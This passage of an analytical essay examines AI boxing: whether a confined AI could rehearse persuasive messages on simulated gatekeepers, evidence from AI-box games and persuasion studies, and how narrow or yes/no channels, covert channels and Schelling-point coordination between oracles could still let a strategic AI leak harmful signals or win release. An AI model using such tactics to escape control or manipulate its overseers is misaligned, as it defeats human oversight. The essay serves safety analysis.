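*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews some of the more favourable results. One group built twins from interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The twins matched people's answers 83 per cent as well as people matched their own when asked again. Twins based only on demographic facts such as age and sex reached 74 per cent. Another project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins had an accuracy of about 0.72, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy people achieved when they repeated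 the questions. This implies that people's own accuracy was only about 0.82, so even a perfect copy of someone's earlier self would make mistakes in predicting their later answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies and compared people and twins on 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748 out of 1. The same language model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of the twins' advantage over random answers therefore came from the model's ability to predict how people in general respond.

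Correlation is more informative about a particular gatekeeper, because it measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher or lower answers than others. Perfect twins would score 1, and twins with no such ability would score 0. The average in these studies was 0.20. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not beat the best version the researchers tried, which scored 0.23.

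In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used Twin-2K-500 to reconstruct 12 behavioural experiments and found even less information about individuals. After they removed the average effect of each experimental condition, the median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for the humans), but the correlation was only 0.003, so the twins gave almost no indication of who would react more strongly than average. In a deliberately easier test, where a person's political party was directly relevant to the answers, the best model, GPT-5.4, reached a correlation of 0.222.

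Better use of the data helps somewhat. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the small model gpt-5.4-nano got 57 per cent of answers exactly right, and 62 per cent when a system learned which of a person's earlier answers to use for each new question. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, to fill in a personality questionnaire as the author of a set of Facebook posts would. But reading the posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models did worst on people whose traits were unusually strong or weak.

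That last result is encouraging for anyone choosing a gatekeeper, since someone chosen for exceptional stubbornness is probably unusual in other ways. Peng and colleagues found a related weakness, that the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. But they also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which an AI company's gatekeepers would probably have.

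A model this poor at telling people apart is very unlikely to make only one mistake in a million about a particular reader. But the researchers chose the questions in these studies, whereas a boxed AI could choose the message whose effect it was most sure about. Understanding average behaviour well might also be enough if some message would work on almost anyone. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

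### Withholding information from the system

Keeping information about people from leaking into the box, as Chalmers wanted, would make an AI's rehearsals less accurate. Password security has a similar defence. NIST recommends that sites scramble each password again with a secret key and store the key separately. A thief who steals the file but not the key can make unlimited guesses but can't tell whether any of them is right.

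A gatekeeper would most obviously hide her name, history and opinions. Peng and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of how much this would help. When they gave the language model only 14 demographic facts about each person instead of more than 500 answers, its accuracy fell from 0.748 to 0.746, which was not a statistically significant change. With no personal facts, its accuracy was 0.734. The correlation fell much further, from 0.20 to 0.15 and then to 0.08. Withholding personal information therefore makes it much harder for the AI to tell one reader from another, but hardly affects how well it can predict readers in general.

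A language model gets that general knowledge from its training. Human writing is full of people persuading, refusing and changing their minds, and it often describes what happened next. This gives the model a written substitute for the lifetime's experience of people that Vinge's imagined prisoner had. To withhold it, developers would have to train the system on something like formal mathematics, with as few traces of human life as possible. Such a system might still prove theorems, but it couldn't understand an ordinary question about a battery.

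The system can also learn from the questions what people want, such as a cheaper battery. Operators could remove personal details from the questions and avoid telling the system which answers they liked. They could also choose the reader at random after the system had written its answer, so that it couldn't rehearse on that specific person. It could still rehearse on its idea of a typical reader, so random selection would be little protection against a message that works on most people.

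## Can a message move a determined reader?

Even an AI that could rehearse a trillion messages would have nothing worth sending if no message would persuade its reader. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue thought no message would persuade him, because he could always just say no. Yudkowsky tested several people who were equally confident. More recently, researchers have measured how far AI models can shift the opinions of thousands of ordinary people, most of whom had no particular reason to resist.

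### The AI-box games

In Yudkowsky's game, one player plays a boxed AI and the other plays its gatekeeper. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper chooses to let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, promising them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. Both men let him out, although neither had been able to imagine what would change his mind.

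The players in those two games agreed on little beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote the detailed rules afterwards. Under his rules, the AI player may lie but can't offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, such as money. The gatekeeper can resist with good arguments, bad arguments or none, and can drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up and can't ask friends for advice. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has produced, the AI player decides what the test shows. After the game, both players must keep everything except the result secret, unless they agree otherwise.

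People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to try it on them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, which brought his total to three wins out of five. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. All he has revealed about his method is that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

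Most other AI players have lost. A LessWrong user called Tuxedage failed at first but has since won some games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports beating SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won every earlier game. Another forum member read the transcript and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which were slightly stricter than Yudkowsky's because the gatekeeper had to consider each message and couldn't browse other websites.

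Tuxedage's next two opponents each paid $300 to play as gatekeeper, and both won. Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning, while Tuxedage had estimated 90 per cent. The other gatekeeper had said less than 1 per cent, and Tuxedage 85 per cent. Tuxedage recounts in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that both gatekeepers said afterwards they had come close to giving in, and that they put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 80 and 90 per cent. Tuxedage's final record was three wins and three losses.

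Datawitch, a software engineer, describes a more recent game in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch was certain of winning and planned to refuse whatever the other player said, but gave in after about four hours. The two players lived together, so the AI player knew a great deal about the gatekeeper. They bet no money on the game and did not announce it publicly in advance.

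### Selection and secrecy

Yampolskiy criticised Yudkowsky's games as "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which largely concedes the first point. The second is only partly right, because the rules both help and handicap the AI player. The most helpful rule lets the AI player decide the results of tests. Alexei agreed to play only if the gatekeeper decided the facts, and he thought he would have lost without the change. A real gatekeeper could also take a week to think, whereas in the game the AI player can announce that the week has passed. But a human AI player has to do in one evening what a far more capable system might attempt over months, and a harmful invention or an attack on the software doesn't count as a win.

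The choice of opponents also affects the results. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only people who seriously proposed boxing as a way to control advanced AI and who said they couldn't imagine being talked out of it. That makes sense for settling an argument with them, but they were unusually interested in AI and may have been unusually open to arguments about it. His later challengers seemed to him merely curious, and he beat only one of the three. The one he beat later wrote of having tried to be indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real reason to win. Five games are also very few, and even if they had been a fair sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

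Players also choose which games to report. One reader of Datawitch's account, who had once won easily as gatekeeper, suspected that such unsurprising wins often go unreported. Suppose AI players win five of 100 games. If all five publish their results but only one in ten winning gatekeepers does, readers will see about 15 reports, and a third of them will be AI wins.

Secrecy creates a different problem. Yudkowsky wanted it because people who knew what had worked on one gatekeeper would say that it wouldn't have worked on them. This happened after *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gave details of a win. A reader replied that someone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what that gatekeeper had done. The reader may have been overconfident, as Yudkowsky could argue, or the gatekeeper may have been unusually easy to persuade, and nobody can judge which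 without a transcript. Another commenter pointed out that a gatekeeper might only have been persuaded to say they had released the AI, perhaps as a public warning about AI. Yudkowsky's two defeats count somewhat against collusion, since he could have arranged to win those games as well. A better safeguard is to have an independent person read the transcript, as Tuxedage did.

Even with these weaknesses, the games are good evidence that a person who can't imagine a persuasive argument may still be persuaded by one. Alexei won his game and still concluded that failing to think of such an argument had been a terrible way to estimate his chances. One honest win by an AI player is enough to show that this kind of confidence can be wrong. But the games don't measure how often a trained gatekeeper with a real system to guard would give in, because every player who gave in knew that there was no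 AI and that nothing would happen. One sceptical reader compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards all day and very rarely get out that way. Like a real gatekeeper, guards have a lot to lose by giving in, but they don't face anyone with superhuman powers of persuasion.

### Measuring persuasion

Experiments avoid many of these problems, because researchers assign people to conversations at random and report failures as well as successes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group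 chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were better than the other people in the study, but not as good as the AI models:

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
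| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

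In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These are large effects for a short chat, but all the participants had agreed to chat with the AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when the AI has to bring up the subject itself. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation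 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from no change. On a broader scale of three questions, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations, and the smaller figure was only just statistically significant.

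One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features after five weeks to encourage talk about the economy. Even among the people it reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

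A gatekeeper who asks an oracle about batteries and then leaves is more like a user of the covert chatbot. The AI-box games are more like the open conversation, because the rules require the gatekeeper to stay and talk about release. An operator who ends the session whenever the AI raises that subject would remove the conditions in which persuasion has worked best. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and to mention basic income at most once per session, whereas a boxed AI would choose when and how to persuade.

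### Warnings

A gatekeeper would know that the machine might be trying to manipulate her. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, measured how much a warning helps. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI argued against participants' political opinions. Some participants first read a short notice that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The notice cut the change in their opinions by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable further difference.

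So a one-paragraph warning removed about half the effect. A gatekeeper would have had far more warning than that, but nobody has measured whether months of training would eliminate the effect. Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you doesn't seem to be enough to resist them. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants could easily tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them by 21 points.

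### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Opening the box is an action, and changing someone's opinion doesn't always change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

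The researchers also compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions. The combinations that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures (a correlation of 0.05). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition before, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

That is reassuring if the gatekeeper believes releasing the AI would be wrong, but much less so if she privately thinks the AI is harmless or that keeping it locked up is unfair. Operators choosing a gatekeeper might therefore learn more from asking what she already thinks about release than from testing how stubborn she is.

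Even if the AI made the reader more willing to act, the size of that shift would matter less than how unwilling she was at first. Suppose people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, and those above a certain threshold do it. If half of them are already above it, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, as in the open conversation about basic income, raises the share to 64 per cent. But if the act is so unthinkable that only one person in 32,000 would do it, the same shift raises the share to about one in 7,300. The act is then four times as likely but still very rare, and it would be rarer if several gatekeepers had to agree. For the AI to have an even chance of persuading an average person, the shift would have to be 11 times as large.

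Nobody knows where a real gatekeeper would be on such a curve, or whether willingness to break a rule changes the same way as an opinion about basic income. The experiments also involved cheap, permitted acts, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus. No ethical researcher could test the question directly by trying to get a guard to release something the guard believes is dangerous.

The averages could also understate the risk. A boxed AI needs only one person to act once, and it could wait until it understood that person well. Apart from the covert chatbot, which had weeks, the AI models in these experiments usually had only a few minutes with each stranger. In Hackenburg and colleagues' debate study, among participants who began by opposing the proposal they discussed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent of those who talked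 to the various groups of human persuaders. An average shift of 13 points therefore included many people who changed sides within a quarter of an hour, although they had probably not promised anyone that they would oppose the policy.

### Images that fool machines and people

Persuasion works through reasons or feelings that the reader could, in principle, describe. More alarmingly, some inputs may bypass judgement altogether. Such inputs exist for computer vision. An adversarial example is a picture with changes that are too small for a person to notice but are calculated to make an image-recognition program mislabel it. The program may confidently identify a bear as a truck.

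*Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) describes experiments that Sohl-Dickstein, Veerabadran and others ran to test whether such changes also affect people. In one, participants saw two pictures, neither of a cat, and had to choose which looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one picture so that machines would classify it as a cat and the other so that machines would classify it as a truck. When they changed pixel brightness by no more than 2 steps on the usual 256-step scale, people's choices shifted by 2 to 3 per cent, so people who would otherwise have split evenly would have picked the "cat" about 52 or 53 times in 100. Larger changes had larger effects.

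Sohl-Dickstein warned that if a trick that works on artificial networks also works slightly on the brain, stronger kinds of manipulation might carry over too. He imagined an AI using a record of everything he had done online to generate video, sound and text tailored to his brain, and thought he "wouldn't stand a chance".

The experiment is relevant to boxing because the researchers calculated the image changes using only computer models, and the changes still had some effect on people. This is a small success for rehearsing an attack on models, but most of the effect did not carry over to people. The same kind of change can make a machine give almost any answer, but it only made people who had no reason to prefer either picture lean very slightly towards one, and it didn't convince them that they were looking at a cat. Text also gives an attacker less room than an image, because a reader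 can see every letter, whereas an attacker can alter a huge number of pixels without the viewer noticing. The result is evidence that human and machine vision share some weaknesses, but it is very weak evidence that a sentence could take control of someone.

### Lasting control and brief lapses

Some people think these early effects will grow until nobody can resist them. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, Steinhardt (2026) defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control of their own beliefs and actions. He expects more and more people to lose some of that control as AI improves, "in the worst case, everyone". He notes that governments, advertisers and AI developers have reasons to exploit any weakness that AI uncovers.

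Steinhardt mentions reports of people who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, including some with no history of mental illness. He also describes a fraud at the engineering firm Arup, where scammers used live deepfakes to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff on a video call. An employee on the call sent them $25.6 million in 15 payments. Steinhardt accepts that many victims of AI so far were already vulnerable, such as children, old people and people with mental illness, but points out that the Arup employee was a typical finance professional.

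These cases suggest different dangers for a gatekeeper. The delusions developed over many hours of conversation, so they are a reason to limit how long any one person spends with the AI, but they don't show that a single message could cause a delusion. The Arup employee was deceived into thinking that senior colleagues wanted the payments, and didn't decide to break a rule. A gatekeeper who would refuse every plea for freedom might still open the box if she believed that her employer had ordered it. Phoning her employer would protect her from that deception in a way that stubbornness would not. An AI that can only send text to one screen would also find it much harder to impersonate her employer than the scammers did, because she would know that the text came from the AI.

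Research on these risks is at an early stage, and a 2026 conference paper, *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, calls it ad hoc and fragmented. Steinhardt calls for independent tests of how AI affects people's minds, which would partly rely on realistic simulations of people. Commenters on his essay objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also show an AI how to affect them. One reply was that large companies can already experiment on their own users, so simulations would mostly help independent evaluators. That may be true of companies, but a boxed AI has no users to experiment on. It would need an accurate simulation of a reader for its rehearsals, so anyone who builds one should not give the AI access to it.

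Another argument is that extreme inputs can't control people for long. A participant made it in an online discussion of a thought experiment in which a great many copies of one person pass questions and answers to each other, and a harmful message might spread from copy to copy. The participant argued that a pattern can persist in such a system only if it repairs itself, meaning that someone who receives a slightly distorted version responds in a way that brings it back towards the original. Ordinary human habits do this, since people who are knocked off balance tend to return to their usual behaviour. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed its viewer would not, because a small error in passing it on would stop it from working. On this view, any lasting influence will look like an exaggerated form of normal human behaviour.

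The persuasion experiments give this view some support, because the effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their debate study again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human ones was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

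But an AI that wants to escape doesn't need lasting influence, because opening the box may take only a few seconds. After SoundLogic lost to Tuxedage, readers asked whether letting the AI out still seemed right. SoundLogic had thought it over and no longer endorsed the decision, describing something like a "let the AI out of the box phase". With a real AI, that change of mind would have come too late. The tendency to drift back protects people only if the box stays closed for some time after the gatekeeper agrees to open it and she can still change her mind during that time.

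## How much a narrower channel helps

Operators who don't want to rely on a reader's willpower can limit how much the AI can tell her. The idea is older than AI boxing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone can run another person's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner.

### The program and the bill

In Lampson's example, a customer gives private data to a service, a program owned by someone else that might calculate her tax from her financial records. The service could harm her by getting the sums wrong or by leaking the records. She could use wrong sums as evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

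Cutting the service off from all other programs would stop every leak, but Lampson called this impractical because a program constantly depends on the system that runs it. The service's owner also needs a copy of the bill, and the service could encode some of the customer's data in the amount. If the amount can be any whole number of cents from $0.00 to $10.23, its 1,024 possible values can carry 10 bits. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and said reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

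Lampson proposed letting the customer work out the bill herself from published prices, so that the service could refuse the job but not choose the amount. This works well for bills, and he pointed out that companies already buy goods this way. It would be useless for an oracle, because the oracle's answer corresponds to the bill, and a gatekeeper who could work out the answer herself wouldn't need to ask.

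### Channels nobody designed

Lampson used the term covert channels for paths that, unlike a bill, nobody intended to carry information. Yampolskiy applies the distinction to AI, where the screen in the next room is a legitimate channel and a covert channel is one that the designers of the box did not anticipate. Lampson thought the number of possible channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

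Such channels have surprised careful people. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that a US military cipher machine gave off a signal from which an eavesdropper could recover the messages, even though the cipher was mathematically unbreakable.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued in *Covert Channels* that many practical high-security systems will never be entirely free of covert channels, because the features that make a system reliable also create them. For example, when the ordinary part of a database sends an update to the secret part, it needs confirmation that the update arrived. But any confirmation can also carry information out of the secret part. Designers can block it, but then the ordinary part has no way to check that the update arrived.

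Lampson proposed dealing with covert channels by making the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern set by the customer, even if that slowed the program down. He recognised that this could require a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage. If a customer's records contain a million bits and the channel can carry only 10 bits a day, leaking all of them would take about 270 years.

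That is reassuring only if she would mind losing the whole file much more than losing the first few bits. Moskowitz and Kang gave an extreme example of how capacity can be misleading. Engineers usually define capacity as a long-run rate. In the example, the first bit takes one clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The long-run rate falls to zero, so the capacity is zero, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" that also includes the message's length and how accurately it arrives.

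### A list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is a boxed AI that can only choose from a list of answers written by its operators. The operators estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. If their estimate is right, there is no escape message for the oracle to find, however intelligent it is.

A length limit is hard to get right because a message's danger depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless if the operators asked whether a battery will last ten years, but it is an escape message if they asked whether to connect the oracle to the internet and promised to do what it says. The limit therefore protects people only if they also choose their questions carefully.

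Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week. The oracle picks one, people act on the answer, and a week later the oracle gets a reward between 0 and 1 based on the company's rank. But investors may buy the shares because the oracle named them. The best questions are those whose right answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent, and the worst are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

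The design also requires the oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. If it cared about later rewards, it could give answers that were each safe alone but led to its release when someone combined them. Whether developers can build a system with such limited aims is a separate problem from the width of the channel.

Several oracles can create the same danger even if each cares only about its own answer. Suppose the operators trust any 5-bit message, but need 10 bits to distinguish the 1,024 possible answers to their question. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They have checked that each oracle's 32 possible messages are safe individually, but the reader receives two messages together, and the operators haven't checked any of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs.

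If one pair would get both oracles released, each has a reason to supply its half, since release would bring both a higher reward. If there is only one such pair, they don't need to communicate, because each can work out its own half and expect the other to do the same.

The operators can prevent this if they can tell whether the first five bits are right before they see the rest. They can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second, so it gains nothing from what happens later. But people often can't check half an answer. For instance, an engineer can't tell whether a battery design works from half its serial number. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that low-bandwidth oracles are best for questions that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

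### A long series of yes/no answers

The narrowest useful list has two entries, yes and no. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would free an oracle that answers a single question. But people who found the answers useful would keep asking, and 190 yes/no answers can carry as much information as one message through the 40-character channel.

An oracle limited to yes/no answers could answer honestly until people trusted it and then start to slant its answers. In principle, a long enough series of answers could also spell out any plan, because any plan can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. A malicious user could get a harmful program this way by asking whether its first digit is 1, then whether its second digit is 1, and so on, although no sensible person would ask for a plan one digit at a time. The yes/no rule slows the oracle down, but it does not limit what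 someone with enough patience can get out of it.

The danger is subtler with honest users. Suppose a team developing a battery asks the oracle 20 questions, each a choice between two options. Together, the answers select one of about a million possible designs. The oracle never sends a blueprint, and the engineers will probably regard the battery as their own work. However, the oracle can choose only among designs that their questions allow, and a bad choice may fail a test. It can slant an answer most safely when both options look about equally good, because neither would surprise anyone.

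The team could write all its questions in advance, so that the oracle couldn't use its answers to steer the team towards more useful questions. But the 20 answers would still select one design out of a million.

The answers to most real yes-or-no questions carry less than a full bit, because people already have some idea of them. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tests this in a guessing game. Two of the six language models tended to open with questions where the answer was yes for only about a fifth of the candidates instead of half, so they lost about a quarter of a bit per round. If the operators are already 90 per cent sure of an answer, an honest oracle gives them less than half a bit on average. A dishonest one could still use the whole bit, but only by sometimes giving the unexpected answer, which the operators are most likely to check.

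### When one bit is enough

Lampson's advice to reduce capacity assumes that a smaller leak does less harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that this assumption fails when the program can choose what to leak.

He returns to the customer and the bill, but supposes that the bill comes from a complicated program she can't inspect, so she can check only that the amount is roughly plausible. She can then guarantee only an upper limit on the leak, which is the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. If each bill can carry one bit and she gets one bill a month, the owner can learn at most 12 bits a year.

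An ordinary program doesn't choose which part of a person's records it leaks, so the few bits that get out will probably be worthless. A strategic program, meaning one that reasons about the effects of what it sends, would send whatever would hurt her most. This could be a single fact, such as whether she has a particular illness or is likely to default on a loan. Limiting how much information such a program can leak therefore doesn't limit the harm.

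This works only if the owner's side knows which fact the bit refers to. The two sides could arrange this in advance, but Schroeder de Witt argues that they may not have to. People who can't communicate often make the same choice anyway, because one option stands out and each expects the other to notice it. Such an option is called a Schelling point. If the illness is obvious to both programs as the most damaging fact in the file, the service only needs to send yes or no.

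The guessing game offers a little indirect evidence that AI models find the same things obvious. In one round with 16 candidates, five of the six models, all from different companies, began with nearly the same question, whether the subject was an individual person. This falls far short of showing that they would agree on the meaning of a secret signal.

Someone might reply that this is only data compression, which confinement theory has always allowed for. Schroeder de Witt accepts that compression is involved, but what worries him is that the sender chooses which facts to keep according to the damage they will do. He also acknowledges that other researchers already measure leaks by their value to an adversary, and that game theorists have long known that a small signal can coordinate people's actions. His own claim is about what a confinement argument can prove. According to him, a limit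 on leaked information supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average amount of information that someone gains by learning it.

Ordinary limits on capacity can work well when the harm requires sending many bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses the theft of an AI model's weights, the huge collection of numbers that makes the model work. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief can't steal more than that by any method. Since weights are hard to compress, a strict enough limit would keep most of a large model inside.

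Whether a customer has the illness is a single yes/no fact. If half of all customers have it, the fact has an entropy of one bit. If one customer in 100 has it, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and the channel's capacity would have to be even lower to stop an AI from sending the fact reliably. A channel that narrow is almost closed, which is why Schroeder de Witt says that stopping a strategic sender takes "removal, not reduction".

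He thinks removal is unrealistic for AI agents that learn their behaviour. Nobody can write a complete specification of what such an agent will do, outsiders can't reliably predict the conventions agents will develop with each other, and capable agents can create covert channels that are very hard to detect.

More capable AI would also help the people watching the channel, but Schroeder de Witt argues that it would help the senders more. Better monitors can interpret messages, test the agents and reduce the channel's capacity. Agents can respond by disguising their messages, by confirming each other's identity so that an investigator can't pose as a partner, and by saving their remaining bits for the most harmful fact. These tactics would use the same planning, coordination and software engineering skills that make the agents useful, so developers are unlikely to leave them out.

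This part of the argument is plausible, but no measurements support it, and it mostly concerns what monitors can learn about the channel. More capable defenders could also get better at limiting the damage after a message gets out. Schroeder de Witt himself recommends designing systems so that whatever gets through can't cause unacceptable harm.

### From a leaking program to a boxed AI

Schroeder de Witt writes about confidential data passed between cooperating programs, where the receiver wants the message and is ready to use it. A gatekeeper isn't waiting for a secret signal, so an unexpected "yes" from an oracle may puzzle her but won't make her release the AI. Schroeder de Witt's most alarming result, that a single bit can be enough for the worst outcome, therefore doesn't apply to a reader who doesn't intend to help.

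But the AI can still choose how to use its bits, so counting them is a poor way to measure the danger. The gatekeeper may also help it by asking the wrong question. The engineers who promised to build whichever of 32 designs the AI named helped it about as much as a secret accomplice could. Before asking, the operators should imagine carrying out every answer on the list, including the one an enemy would choose. If none of them would do serious harm, the AI's goals matter much less.

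Sometimes the output also reaches a reader that might cooperate with the boxed AI. The gatekeeper might give the answer to another AI model to summarise, or store it where a later copy of the same system will read it. If that reader shares the boxed AI's aims, Schroeder de Witt's argument applies almost unchanged, and the gatekeeper may pass on a message without knowing it is there.

### What a few bits are worth

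A narrow channel also limits the good that an AI can do. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much a weaker model could gain from a stronger one through ten yes/no answers. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried a problem and wrote ten questions about its own solution. The stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, answered them, and Haiku revised its work. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

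Ten bits appear to go a long way, but Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions, with no help from Opus:

| Test | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28% | 37% | 37% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 36% | 38% | 52% |
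| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Across all eight tests, Opus's answers added an average of only about 2 percentage points to what Haiku achieved alone. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the researchers showed Opus the correct solutions. In 31 per cent of the successful corrections, Opus had answered yes to every question, so Haiku found the mistake itself while checking its work. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small, inconsistent gains.

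The answers helped most when Haiku happened to ask about its actual mistake. In one case, it asked whether it had understood "10 times more" correctly, and the answer "no" showed it where it had gone wrong. When it was too confused to ask about the real problem, the answers were accurate but didn't help. Better questions from Opus helped a good deal on the programming tasks, but a boxed AI that also wrote the questions would send out far more than ten bits, because the questions are text.

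In principle, a small model could find the first five decimal places of the square root of 17 by asking 17 yes/no questions, because there are 100,000 possibilities and each well-chosen question rules out half of those that remain. The same method would let a malicious user extract a harmful program one digit at a time. Rinberg and colleagues say that no series of yes/no questions would help the model find the square root, but a skilled questioner can get much more out of a yes/no channel than this implies.

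Making messages vaguer instead of shorter also makes them less useful. *SNEAK* (2026) tested whether language models can send useful messages without revealing too much, and found that generic messages leaked less but were less helpful. Humans were much better than the models at being helpful without leaking, so the tradeoff depends partly on the sender's skill. A boxed AI might have that skill but not use it for the operators' benefit.

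A few bits are most valuable when people can list the options themselves but would need a lot of time or money to try them all. If building and testing a battery takes a year, a 5-bit answer that picks the best of 32 designs could save decades of work. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar use for research funding. The operators fund the project that the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Good questions of this kind take some effort to find, and Armstrong offered $1,000 for them in *Contest* (2019).

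People need a wider channel if they want an idea that isn't on their list. Five bits can pick out one of 32 known batteries, but they can't describe a new one or carry a proof that runs to millions of lines. A computer can check such a proof before anyone acts on it, but no equally reliable test exists for a new battery design.

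## Checking the output before anyone acts on it

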